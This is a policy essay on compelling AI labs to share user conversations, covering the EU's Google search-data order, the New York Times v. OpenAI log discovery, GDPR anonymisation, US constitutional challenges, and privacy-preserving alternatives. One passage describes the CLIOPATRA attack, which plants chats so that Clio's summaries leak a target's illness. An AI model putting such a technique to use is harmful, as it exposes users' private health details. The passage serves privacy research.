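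It is hard to know how much of the criticism was independent. PPC Land reports that Google contacted more than 60 academics, think tanks, trade groups and others about the Commission's public consultation. At least 30 of them responded, mostly with views like Google's, and Google confirmed that it had paid several respondents for taking part. The Commission says it judged every response on its merits.

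Under the final rules, a search made entirely of common words will pass even if nobody else has ever typed that combination, a weakness acknowledged in the more favourable Wolters Kluwer essay. As the example of the widowed nurse with twins shows, such a combination can point to one person. Conversations, unlike most searches, are often long enough to contain that many facts.

### The appeal, and the American case

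Google took the Commission to court on September 29, 2026. The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026) reports that Google also asked the General Court in Luxembourg for interim measures, which would suspend the order while the case continues. Google argues that the order could seriously harm European users' privacy. In a statement quoted in Schwartz's *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data* (2026), the company complained of having to share private searches "without sufficient anonymization". Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026) adds that Google objects to sharing the data without users' knowledge or consent.

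No ruling on suspension is publicly known as of early December 2026. Under the Commission's timetable, Google had to finish the anonymised dataset by November and must set final prices by January 2027, so rivals could receive data early that year. Until they do, nobody can tell whether the data improves their search engines or whether the safeguards work in practice.

In September 2025, US judge Amit Mehta ordered Google to share search data with "qualified competitors", after finding that it had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. These competitors can include AI companies. To qualify, a company must show that it plans to compete in search, meet data-security standards, accept regular audits and pose no risk to national security. A technical committee of outside experts recommends the security standards, audits recipients and advises on how to protect users' privacy before Google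 shares their data.

According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Officially Appeals Search Monopoly Ruling*, Google must provide some data from its web index, some data on how people use its search engine, and search results that competitors can show their own users. PPC Land's *Google appeals DOJ search ruling, asks to pause data sharing remedies* reports that the court left out advertising data. Google has appealed this ruling too. In *Why we’re appealing the DOJ Search distribution case*, Mulholland (2026) announced in January that the company had asked the court to pause the data sharing during the appeal, again citing privacy.

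The American remedy is a weaker precedent for a law on sharing conversations, because it punishes a company for breaking the law. The EU duty applies to Google because of its size and position, without any finding of wrongdoing, and a duty on frontier labs would probably have to work the same way.

### The EU steps applied to a chat

Suppose a bus driver in Ireland has sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that often affects the lungs, and sends a chatbot ten messages about her illness and her job. The table shows what would happen to each message if the lab treated it as a search. It assumes that more than 50 people have searched for each term except the name of her employer, a small local company.

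| | Message | Characters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | sarcoidosis | 11 | Kept |
| 2 | sarcoidosis and driving a bus | 29 | Kept and linked to message 1 |
| 3 | My consultant found it in my lungs in March and put me on 40 mg of prednisolone a day | 85 | Removed: too long |
| 4 | Do I have to tell my boss? | 26 | Kept |
| 5 | I drive the school run for Kilbrannock Coaches | 46 | Removed: rare term |
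| 6 | What if they move me to the depot and cut my pay? | 49 | Kept |
| 7 | No, I meant while I'm off sick | 30 | Kept |
| 8 | Write my manager a letter explaining the diagnosis and asking for day shifts until my scan in June | 98 | Removed: too long |
| 9 | Make it shorter and leave out the steroids | 42 | Kept |
| 10 | Sarcoidosis group for bus drivers near Kenmare? | 47 | Kept |

Seven of the ten messages survive, wherever the limit for English falls between 50 and 75 characters, but most of them are of little use for training. Message 7 corrects a missing answer, and message 9 asks for changes to a missing letter. The two longest messages, which contain the medical facts and the main task, are gone. Only the first two messages remain linked, because the second contains the first.

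The chatbot's replies would be left out as well. The order covers what people typed and which results they saw and clicked, and most replies would be far over the length limit. Another developer could still use the remaining user messages as short test questions, but it couldn't see what the first model had got wrong.

The steps also don't fully protect her. Message 10 consists of common terms, but Kenmare is a small town with few bus drivers. A colleague who read it could probably guess who wrote it and so learn that she was ill. The colleague could then look for other messages about the same disease from the same region on the same day. The Commission's experts found that related searches are easier to link than unrelated ones, and the messages in a chat are usually related.

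The decision has a stricter rule for AI Mode, the part of Google's search engine most like a chatbot. Google shares only the first query of each session. Under that rule, only the word "sarcoidosis" would be left of her conversation.

### What carries over to conversation logs

A lab could loosen the length limit by basing it on chat messages instead of searches. Messages 3 and 8 would then probably be kept, along with the details that could identify her. Longer messages would also fail the test for rare terms more often. If one word in 100 is rare, the chance of containing no rare words is 96% for a four-word search (0.99^4), 37% for a 100-word message and 5% for a 300-word reply. Masking only the rare words would keep more text, but would also leave more clues about the writer.

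Linking messages from the same person is an even harder problem. The Commission protects people mainly by separating their searches, and most searches still make sense alone. A conversation loses much of its meaning if the lab separates the messages, but keeping them together gives an attacker the kind of connected record that the EU method is designed to break up.

The method would also do little to protect other people mentioned in chats, such as a sister whose drinking worries the user. The DMA's anonymisation duty doesn't cover them, and a law on conversations could protect them only by requiring labs to remove more of the text.

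The rules on access would transfer much more easily. Eligibility checks, separate computing environments, deletion dates and audits don't depend on whether a file contains searches or conversations. They also let regulators correct mistakes, which wouldn't be possible after an open release. The Commission will review its measures every two years, and it can reopen the decision sooner if new attacks work. It could then change what Google shares in future, while recipients delete what they already have.

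These rules take a lot of work to write and enforce. The Commission sent Google 32 requests for information before it adopted the decision, and had to settle details as small as how to count the words in a query. A regulator would need at least as much technical skill to write rules for conversations. The eligibility tests would also need to change. Academics and small developers could benefit most from a lab's data, but they rarely have 50,000 monthly users or €50 million.

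The biggest difference is that the EU forbids recipients to train general-purpose models on the data, which is the main thing the proposed requirement would have them do. That ban makes the other safeguards easier to enforce, because a search company can keep the data in one place and use it to improve one part of its product. A developer that trained its chatbot on other people's conversations would carry what the model had learned out of the secure environment into a public product. Testing fits the EU approach better, since a developer could run its model on the conversations inside that environment and take out only the failure rates.

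A legislature could permit training only for alignment, but auditors would find this rule harder to check than the EU's ban, because the same training often makes a chatbot both safer and more popular.

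## Whether the law could compel a release, and what it forbids

No legislature appears to have required an AI company to publish its users' conversations, but an American court has required OpenAI to give 20 million user conversations to the news organisations suing it.

### The ChatGPT logs in the New York Times case

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles without permission to build their models, and other publishers later joined. The publishers asked in May 2024 for conversations related to their work, to find out how often ChatGPT reproduces it. OpenAI replied that it couldn't easily search its stored logs, so the two sides negotiated over a sample of them.

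The publishers first proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion conversations. OpenAI offered 20 million, and the publishers asked the court for 120 million before accepting OpenAI's figure. In October 2025 they demanded every conversation in the sample, and OpenAI refused. OpenAI (2025) said in a court filing that it wanted to search the sample for passages matching the publishers' articles, hand over only those conversations, and use software labels to describe the rest. The publishers estimated that 0.001% to 0.006% of conversations were directly relevant, or 200 to 1,200 out of 20 million.

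Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample in November 2025 and declined to reconsider in December. She reasoned that conversations that reproduce articles are relevant to the publishers' claims, and the rest to OpenAI's fair use defence. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists three safeguards that satisfied her on privacy: the sample was a tiny part of tens of billions of logs, OpenAI would de-identify it, and a protective order limited what the recipients could do with it.

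In its objections to District Judge Sidney Stein, OpenAI argued that de-identification removes names and numbers but leaves private matters such as a user's finances or immigration status. Wang had also refused to make the Times hand over its own staff's chats with OpenAI's models, which contained the same kind of information. And in *SEC v. Rajaratnam* (2010), a federal appeals court had overturned an order to disclose thousands of wiretapped conversations, partly because the order wasn't limited to relevant ones. In a letter quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI compared the demand to letting people who sue Google read the emails of tens of millions of Gmail users.

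Stein upheld the orders on January 5, 2026. He thought ChatGPT users had a weaker privacy interest than people whose calls the government had wiretapped, because they had voluntarily given their words to OpenAI, which keeps them in the normal course of business. According to *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs*, he also noted that OpenAI had cited no case requiring a judge to choose the least burdensome option. He could overturn Wang's orders only if she had made a clear error or misapplied the law.

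After the ruling, the News Plaintiffs (2026) filed a motion for sanctions, which says that OpenAI's first version of the sample, in December 2025, contained more than 19 billion redactions. Wang put this at over a thousand per conversation and called the data "unusable". OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions in January, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence. The publishers also allege that OpenAI replaced about a tenth of the conversations they had chosen, partly because it kept deleting logs after Wang had told it to stop. 24matins' *La guerre du copyright entre la presse américain et OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI rejects the accusations and says it was protecting users.

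In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million conversations. They date from before OpenAI installed a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected text, according to *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (Bloomberg Law, 2026). *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) reports that the two sides were to discuss privacy safeguards in a confidential conference. In early November the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on summary judgment, which could settle some or all of the case without a trial, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

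### Why the orders don't support publication

Publication would remove the protective order, one of Wang's three safeguards. The recipients in the lawsuit are known lawyers and experts, and a judge can punish them if they misuse the conversations. Nobody has that power over an unknown person who downloads a public file. The order at least keeps the file away from a user's employer or former partner. *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats*, a critical commentary, calls both the order and the de-identification "nonsense" as protection, which goes too far in the case of the order.

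A general release would also have a different purpose from court-ordered disclosure. A court can make a company disclose private records because the other side needs them as evidence, and the judge has to weigh that need against the burden of disclosure. A general release would have no such limit, since almost any conversation might help someone improve a model.

Still, parts of the case would help a legislature. Stein's view of users' privacy makes it harder for a lab to argue that conversations are beyond the law's reach. The work required is also a weak objection to basic de-identification. An OpenAI engineer estimated that de-identifying 20 million conversations would take one person three to four weeks, at a fifth of their time. The redactions show, though, that a reluctant lab can comply with an order and still deliver data nobody can use.

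### The European test of anonymity

European privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), doesn't apply to anonymous data, so a lab that truly anonymised its users' conversations could publish them without meeting the law's conditions for sharing personal data. In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, adopted draft guidance on when data counts as anonymous and opened it to public consultation.

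Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), the same file can be personal data for one holder and anonymous for another. For example, a hospital may be able to identify the patients in a file while an independent research institute that receives it can't. If anyone can download a file, the relevant recipients include a user's colleagues, neighbours and relatives, as well as investigative journalists, unethical companies and criminals. The board also warns against assuming that nobody would be motivated to identify people, because motives are hard to assess and can change.

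If a dataset meets all three of the guidelines' criteria, its owner can safely treat it as anonymous. The conversation of the Irish bus driver with sarcoidosis shows why published chats would often fail to meet them.

- **No record isolation.** The data must not contain a combination of details that is unique to one person. Almost any long conversation contains one. Splitting the driver's chat into separate messages would help, but her request for a sarcoidosis group for bus drivers near Kenmare would probably still be unique.
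- **No linkage.** Nobody should be able to match a record to information about the same person held elsewhere. If the driver had posted about her illness on a patients' forum, someone could connect the post to her chat. A conversation about the plot of a novel would be much harder to link to anything.
- **No inference.** Nobody should be able to use the data to learn something about a particular person that could affect that person's rights or interests. A reader who learns from thousands of chats that people with sarcoidosis worry about steroids has learned something general. A colleague who learns that this driver has sarcoidosis has learned something that could affect her job.

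To test for inference, the lab could remove the driver's messages from the file and check whether the colleague could still reach the same conclusion. If the colleague could not, the conclusion depended on the driver's data.

Conversations that fail one criterion may still be anonymous. A request for a limerick about a trombone-playing teapot, for example, may be unique without revealing anything about who made it. When a criterion isn't met, the lab has to examine whether anyone could single out the person by means they are reasonably likely to use. The chance of this must be insignificant, but it need not be zero. An attack also doesn't count if the attacker can't tell its one correct guess from the wrong ones, which matters because many attacks on anonymised text produce false matches.

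But the chance of being identified must be insignificant for everyone in the file. If a stranger could identify ten people in a file of a million chats, the lab has to treat the whole file as containing personal data unless it can separate out those ten. This is stricter in spirit than the Digital Markets Act order on Google's searches, which tolerates a few identifiable people.

Terms of use would do little to help an open release pass. The EDPB accepts contracts only as a supplement to technical protection, since people can change or ignore them. A criminal ban on re-identification, which Britain has had since 2018, would help more because the board generally assumes that people obey the law. But the board drops that assumption if there is evidence that the ban is poorly enforced or that some recipients are not subject to it, and an open release would have recipients all over the world.

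A small set of carefully rewritten chats might pass the test, but millions of raw conversations with only the names removed almost certainly would not. Controlled access has a better chance, because the lab can limit who sees the data and what other information they can combine with it.

### What follows if the data is still personal

If published conversations are personal data, the lab needs one of the GDPR's legal grounds for publishing them, and so does every developer that trains on them. A legal obligation is one of these grounds, but only if it comes from the law of the EU or a member state. A US law wouldn't count, so it would put a lab in a difficult position unless it excluded users in Europe, which would remove many of the conversations in European languages from the release.

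An EU law could provide the legal ground for a release, but it would have to be proportionate. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck down a rule that opened registers of companies' ultimate owners to the general public, when an earlier version had limited access to people with a legitimate interest. The court found that this public access seriously interfered with the owners' privacy and that the legislature hadn't shown it to be strictly necessary. Conversations about illness and marriage are much more sensitive than share ownership, so a law requiring open release would probably meet the same objection.

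Information about health, sex life, religion, political opinions and similar matters has extra protection. To use it, a company generally needs the person's explicit consent or one of a short list of exemptions. If a file mixes such information with ordinary data and the company can't handle the two separately, the stricter rules apply to the whole file. If a lab published a million chats and couldn't separate out the few thousand medical ones, those rules would apply to all million.

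People could also ask the lab to erase their conversations. A company that has made personal data public and then has to erase it must take reasonable steps to tell others using the data about the request. After an open release, the lab wouldn't know who was using the data. It might also not know which conversation belonged to the person asking, because it would have deleted the link to their account.

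Successful anonymisation wouldn't remove every duty either. The lab handles personal data while anonymising it, so it needs a legal ground for that step and, for medical chats, one of the exemptions. If the lab was already using the chats for the same purpose, the EDPB presumes the existing ground still applies, but helping competitors would probably count as a new purpose.

### Consent

Users have agreed to less than a release would require. When OpenAI objected to preserving users' deleted chats, Stein suggested that its user agreement already allowed it to keep data for legal proceedings, according to *NYT to start searching deleted ChatGPT logs after beating OpenAI in court*. Users can learn from a clause like that that a court might see their chats, but few would take it as a warning that anyone could download them.

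European law is stricter about notice. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the Court of Justice held that when an organisation collects people's data, it must tell them who will receive it, even if the recipients won't be able to identify anyone. Labs didn't tell past users that their chats would go to every other developer, which is a strong reason to apply any duty to release chats only to those held after the law comes into force.

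In the United States, Congress could override a company's promises to its customers, though a state might find this harder because the Constitution limits state laws that impair contracts. Such a law could still be unfair to people who wrote their messages under the old promises. Applying it only to new chats would be fairer, but users who knew about it might stop asking about abuse or illness, where a bad answer can do great harm.

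Legislatures could instead let users choose, with labs releasing a chat only if the user agrees (opt-in) or unless the user objects (opt-out). If 5% of all chats concerned a serious illness and people were more reluctant to share those, they would make up less than 5% of the released chats.

| Rule | Ordinary chats released | Illness chats released | Share of all chats released | Illness chats in the release |
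|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-in | 10% | 2% | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| Opt-out | 90% | 60% | 88.5% | 3.4% |

The release percentages are invented, but the pattern is plausible. Opt-in produces a much smaller and more biased file. The size hardly matters, because a lab with a billion chats would still release 96 million. The bias is a bigger problem for developers who want to know how often a failure happens. The lab could publish the true share of illness chats so that others could give the released ones more weight, but this wouldn't help if people with the most serious problems never shared anything.

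In Europe, silence and pre-ticked boxes don't count as consent, so a lab that used opt-out would need another legal ground. For health data, it would usually still need explicit consent. With opt-in, users can withdraw their consent later, but the lab can't recall copies it has already released.

### Challenges to an American statute

A lab would probably argue first that the law takes its property. The Fifth Amendment forbids the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation, and in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) the Supreme Court held that this protection can cover trade secrets. Monsanto had submitted safety data to get approval for pesticides, and the government wanted to use the data when considering competitors' products and to disclose some of it publicly. The court held that this could be a taking of data submitted when the government promised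 confidentiality, but not of data submitted later, when Monsanto knew the government could use and disclose it and chose to apply anyway.

Each user knows what they wrote, but a lab can still claim the whole collection as a trade secret because competitors don't have it. A legislature could reply that a lab which collects chats after the law takes effect knows the terms, as Monsanto did, but two later rulings have weakened that argument. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that let the state publish the ingredients of each cigarette brand. Judges in the majority didn't accept that permission to sell a legal product was a fair exchange for the companies' secrets. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument about raisin growers in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015).

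The government could better answer a takings claim by offering to cover the labs' loss, because the Fifth Amendment requires compensation but doesn't forbid the taking. The compensation might be very large if courts valued the conversations by what competitors gained from them. Leaving out the model's replies would reduce the amount.

Labs could also claim that the law violates the First Amendment by compelling them to speak. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), which concerned pharmacies' records of what doctors prescribe, the Supreme Court treated creating and sharing information as speech. Courts are more lenient when a law requires businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information, a standard from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a case about lawyers' advertising. A legislature would argue that a log is a factual record of what a product did, like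 the test results a drug company has to report, and that publishing it doesn't commit the lab to any opinion.

That argument is fairly strong for the text of the conversations but weaker for the lab's labels. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech and extremism. The judges thought this forced companies to give opinions on controversial subjects. A law that required labs to publish which chats they considered hateful or extremist could be blocked for the same reason. Labels for plain failures, such as a tool error that the model did not report, would be easier to defend.

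In December 2025 the AI company xAI made both the property and speech arguments in a suit against a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Labs would have a stronger case against a law that required them to release the data itself.

Labs have made privacy promises, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that break such promises. In 2004 it accused Gateway Learning, which sold a reading course, of renting out customers' details after promising not to, and of changing its privacy policy to cover data it had already collected. In 2010 Netflix cancelled a second contest based on customers' film ratings after the FTC raised privacy concerns and customers sued.

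This is the weakest of the three challenges to a federal statute, because a company that publishes data when Congress requires it isn't breaking its word for profit, and privacy policies usually allow disclosures that the law demands. The lab's description of the file would still matter. In a 2012 report, the FTC said that a company treating data as de-identified should take reasonable steps to de-identify it, promise not to re-identify anyone, and require recipients by contract not to try. A lab could attach such terms to a public download, but it couldn't check whether anyone followed them.

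### Laws that already give access

The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms and search engines, comes closest of any law to giving outsiders access to chatbot data. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, a category for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the extra duties of that designation.

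One of them is to give data to researchers. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) describes two routes. Vetted researchers can request non-public data to study systemic risks, such as harm to elections, public health or children, and to check whether the company's countermeasures work. Other researchers, including those at non-profit groups, can get data that is already public on the service. AlgorithmWatch, a European research and advocacy group, is using the first route to investigate whether Google's AI-written answers take readers away from news sites.

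It isn't clear whether researchers could obtain ordinary ChatGPT conversations. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, reads the designation as covering the part of ChatGPT that retrieves information but not the chat function. Vermeulen and Lemoine think it could reach further, because OpenAI must also assess risks from "related systems", and the chat function may be one. They also point out that the Commission designated Snapchat's social network but not its private messages. The Commission will probably have to settle the question once researchers start making requests.

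Even a broad reading wouldn't help most developers, because a rival company couldn't use this route to get conversations for training. Vetted researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and show that they can keep the data secure. A university team might use the data to measure how often ChatGPT encourages self-harm, but it would have to publish its results free of charge. OpenAI could ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets.

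Competition law might eventually do more for rivals. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the EU could one day name OpenAI a gatekeeper under the Digital Markets Act because ChatGPT now counts as a search engine. OpenAI would then have to share search data as Google does, though probably only from the parts of ChatGPT that search the web.

Other laws mostly require reports about AI systems. The EU's AI Act lets officials demand documents from developers and test their models. A California law on companion chatbots requires operators to report, from July 2027, how often they referred users to crisis services, without identifying anyone. In Britain, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets ministers write rules giving researchers safety information from online services, and those services might come to include some chatbots. The main American proposal for researcher access, the Platform Accountability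 and Transparency Act, was designed for social media.

No law in force appears to give rival developers a right to a lab's conversations. European users have a right to move the personal data they have supplied from one company to another, at least where the first company relies on their consent or a contract to process it. That right should cover the messages they typed, but it is less clear whether it covers the model's replies. A small developer could ask users to send it their chats under this right, but it would have to persuade each user individually.

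## Narrower ways to share what conversations teach

A lab can share much of what it learns from user conversations without publishing them. It could release summaries, let users donate their own chats, create artificial data that resembles real chats, run other people's tests on its own servers, or report individual failures. These methods vary a lot in how they help other developers. For example, donated chats can be used to train a model, while summaries mostly help people understand how others use chatbots.

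### Summaries of many conversations

Anthropic has a tool that turns large numbers of chats into short descriptions with counts. The company introduced it as Clio in 2024 and renamed it Anthropic Insights in August 2026. The paper *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works.

1. A model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wanted. Its instructions tell it to leave out private details.
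2. Software turns the answers into lists of numbers and groups similar ones together.
3. The tool drops any group with too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A model reads a sample from each remaining group and writes a title and a short description, again without private details.
5. Another model checks the descriptions and removes any group whose description still contains something private.

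Suppose 4,000 of 250,000 conversations were about disputing a bill. A researcher would see a description of that group and its share, 1.6%, but none of the conversations.

Tamkin and colleagues tested the tool on 19,476 artificial chats with known topics, and it put 94% of them in the right category. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49. At that rate a billion would cost less than $500,000, so money isn't the main obstacle to sharing summaries.

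Summaries can reveal safety problems that other developers may share. Anthropic found that its software for detecting misuse often missed translations of sexually explicit text, but wrongly flagged job seekers' CVs and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. Another company could check its own filters for the same mistakes. But outsiders get a version of the summarising tool that hides small groups, while Anthropic's version for safety work has no minimum group size and can trace results back to accounts. Tamkin and colleagues also warn that even the full version is no use for finding a single case of extreme misuse, because it looks for patterns across many conversations.

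### The 2026 pilot with outside researchers

In spring 2026 Anthropic let three outside groups it already knew design their own studies with the tool. They were the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. Stanford and Oxford studied chats on Claude's website, while METR studied sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. None of the studies included business customers' data.

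The researchers never saw a raw conversation. Their contracts let Anthropic review the results only to protect users' privacy and its own confidential information, to hold back anything that would help people break its rules, and to check accuracy. The researchers could publish findings that made the company look bad.

Anthropic withheld or altered some groups because they described ways around its safeguards. These groups made up 4.28% of conversations in the Stanford study, 3.85% in the Oxford study and 2.96% in METR's. The Oxford figure excludes one question whose results Anthropic removed entirely because it suspected that bad wording had produced misleading groups.

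Stanford's researchers found that more than half of the conversations involved consequential tasks, meaning work that affects other people or is hard to undo. These tasks were most common when people wanted professional guidance, especially on legal or financial questions. Oxford's early results link refusals and disagreement from Claude to pushback from users, and METR's suggest that newer models save programmers more time. A rival developer could reasonably test its model more thoroughly on legal and financial advice in response. It would have to write those tests itself, because the results contain no examples of what people asked or where Claude went wrong.

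Anthropic admits that the pilot will be hard to expand because it was slow and took a lot of work. Staff reviewed every group description by hand. The company also admits that errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the underlying conversations. Its teams deal with this by rewording their questions over several weeks. Outside researchers couldn't do that without a new privacy review each time, so they practised on WildChat, where they could compare the answers with the chats. But WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic, and some questions that worked on WildChat produced misleading categories on Claude's data.

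The errors are probably worst for questions about misbehaviour. When asked what Claude did wrong in each conversation, the model will find a fault even where there is none, and it may describe ordinary legal guidance as "uncredentialed legal advice". If one conversation in 100 contained a real fault and the model wrongly found one in 3% of the others, about three-quarters of the faults it reported would be false. Anthropic advises researchers not to use the groups to measure how common a harm is, which is one of the things another developer would most like to know. Questions with fixed answers, including one for "nothing notable", should give better figures.

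### How private the summaries are

Before publishing the pilot's results, Anthropic gave them to privacy specialists at Imperial College London, who had two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits to try to identify someone. They couldn't identify any users, but they linked one group to a popular open-source project with high confidence, because the group's description repeated the project's distinctive phrases. This didn't expose any person or organisation, but Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users per group substantially and to change how the tool writes descriptions.

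The specialists had only two weeks and worked only from the published results. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) studied an attacker who also plants conversations in the data. They ran their own copy of Clio on WildChat chats mixed with artificial chats about illnesses, and assumed that the attacker already knew the target's age, gender and some symptoms. The planted chats could make the tool's summaries disclose the target's illness. In the most vulnerable set-up, the attacker learned the illness in 65% of cases and was almost never wrong. With Claude models and five known symptoms, the attacker learned the illness of 26% of targets when the tool processed 1,000 chats, but only 2% when it processed 100,000.

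Annamalai and colleagues argue that the Imperial College audit doesn't rule out their attack, because a researcher who knows a study's design, or a friend of that researcher, could plant chats at the right time. Anthropic may be underestimating determined attackers when it says planting chats is too difficult to be worthwhile, given the scale of the campaign it has blamed on Alibaba. But an attacker can't make the target's own chat appear in the sample. If people had 100 million conversations with Claude during the study period, a sample of 250,000 would have a 0.25% chance of including any particular one. The risk to any one person therefore looks very small, though a law that required much larger samples would increase it.

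Google has a tool with a stronger privacy guarantee than Clio. Tamkin and colleagues thought it would be difficult to apply differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data can affect a result, to summaries as detailed as Clio's. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) did so in *Urania* by using differentially private methods to group conversations and extract keywords from each group, then having a model write summaries from those keywords. Kairouz helped develop Urania and also helped attack Clio.

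Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, applied it to 2.1 million Gemini conversations about creating and editing images. The total ε for their statistics was at most 0.04, so adding one conversation could raise the chance of any published result by no more than about 4%. The guarantee applies to single conversations, so someone with many in the sample would have less protection.

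The results consisted of about 830 group summaries and the share of conversations in each group that had features such as a request to remove an object from a picture. Readers can learn little about alignment from these, but a lab could use the same method to count how often its model's replies included a false claim to have used a tool. Other developers would then get reliable failure rates for each kind of task, with very little risk to users.

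### Letting users donate their chats

Donated chats are real conversations, so another developer can use them for training as well as testing. Donors can also know what they are agreeing to. WildChat asked people for permission twice before they could start chatting. The second request, quoted in *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), was much clearer than a clause in a privacy policy: "By clicking OK, I agree that my data may be published or shared."

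Volunteers have already supplied a lot of data. According to *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026), the newer WildChat collection runs to July 2025, and its public version contains about 3.2 million conversations. Arena Human Preference 140K, from the Chatbot Arena website, pairs conversations from April to July 2025 with users' votes on which of two replies was better. The Arena data may be more useful for studying preferences than a lab's raw records, which usually lack both a second reply and a vote.

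The ShareLM plugin has attracted few users, although its makers designed it to take little effort. A banner shows when it is recording, and one click pauses the recording. Ten people who tried it rated their first experience 4.7 out of five on average, which suggests that awkward software isn't the main problem. People have to hear about the plugin, install it and use a supported website on a computer. The NYU Center for Social Media & Politics points out that outside tools can capture very little of what people do on their phones.

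Labs could remove most of these obstacles by adding a "donate this chat" button to their apps. If one in 1,000 of ChatGPT's 900 million users donated ten conversations each, that would make nine million, almost three times as many as in the public version of the newer WildChat collection. A legislature could require labs to offer the button while keeping donation voluntary for users.

Donors differ from other users, and the NYU researchers concede that nobody can fully measure how. A questionnaire can show that too few older people took part, but not which chats donors kept back. WildChat has other problems. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) set aside 677,000 conversations, about a fifth of the public collection, mostly because they seemed to come from shared networks. Its main analysis also excluded everything from September 2024 onwards, because sudden spikes in activity suggested that much of the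 later traffic wasn't ordinary conversation. These problems matter more for estimating how common a failure is than for finding examples to train on.

The NYU researchers argue that donated chats raise no complicated privacy questions about other people, since OpenAI's terms say that users own both their messages and the replies. This is the weakest part of their case, because a man who donates a chat about his sister's drinking can't consent for her. Annamalai and colleagues reproduce medical questions from WildChat, several of them about children, and one includes a boy's first name. Some of these questions may be exam exercises, but a reader can't tell which.

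Donation at least leaves the decision to someone who knows the people involved. A man donating a chat about his sister can tell that a neighbour would recognise her, whereas filtering software would miss the identifying details because they are common words. A lab could ask donors whether the conversation describes somebody else. Many would ignore the question, so the lab should probably still filter donated chats before publishing them.

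### Artificial data based on real prompts

A lab could also train a model to write prompts like its users' and share only the model's prompts. In *Privacy-Preserving Instructions for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024), Yu, Kairouz and colleagues tested this at Google with 180,000 real prompts from the Chatbot Arena website.

1. They fine-tuned a 13B Llama model on the real prompts, limiting how much any one prompt could change the model and adding random noise.
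2. The model wrote a million artificial prompts.
3. Software sorted these into 1,000 groups and counted how many real prompts were closest to each group, again with noise.
4. They kept 180,000 artificial prompts, chosen so that each group had about the same share as it did among the real ones.

GPT-3.5 answered the prompts, and Yu and colleagues trained a 7B Llama model on the results. GPT-4 then compared the Llama model's answers with those of a model trained on prompts from academic language tests. A higher ε means weaker privacy.

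| Prompts used for training | ε | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Academic prompts | Not applicable | 50% |
| Real prompts, with noise added during training | 5.94 | 60.7% |
| Artificial prompts | 2.91 | 65.6% |
| Artificial prompts | 5.98 | 67.8% |
| Real prompts, without protection | None | 68.9% |

Quality fell by only about one point at the weaker privacy level and three points at the stronger one. Artificial prompts also worked about as well as real ones in reinforcement learning. The formal guarantee is loose, though. An ε of 5.98 allows one prompt to change the probability of a result by a factor of almost 400, and even 2.91 allows a factor of 18. The guarantee also covers each prompt separately, so it is weaker for someone who wrote hundreds. Actual attacks may achieve far less than these limits allow, but a lab promising strong mathematical protection would need a lower ε and would probably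 lose more quality.

The same approach can produce preference data. Gao and Yang (2026), in *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment*, used real people's choices to train five small reward models, each representing a different set of tastes, adding noise to protect those people's privacy. They then took public prompts, had a language model write five replies to each, and used the reward models to pick the best and worst. The resulting data contains none of the original users' words.

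At an ε of 2, a small model trained on this artificial data won 56.5% of comparisons with the preferred human-labelled replies, while the same model trained on the real data won 38.7%. The artificial data did better mostly because a better model had written its replies. In another test, a Llama model won 59.1% when trained on real data, 60.3% when trained on artificial data with replies written by a Qwen model, and only 42.3% when a Llama model wrote the replies. Gao and Yang report that their method still beat private training on real data when both used the same prompts or reply-writing model. Even so, a developer's results would depend heavily on which model wrote the replies.

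Artificial data is a poor way to share rare failures. If only one person has tried a particular jailbreak, the privacy guarantee limits how closely the generator can reproduce it. Common biases in users' judgements, such as a taste for flattery, would still carry over. Yu and colleagues generated single prompts, and long conversations with corrections would be harder to generate. Their method therefore best suits common requests, which public chat collections already cover fairly well.

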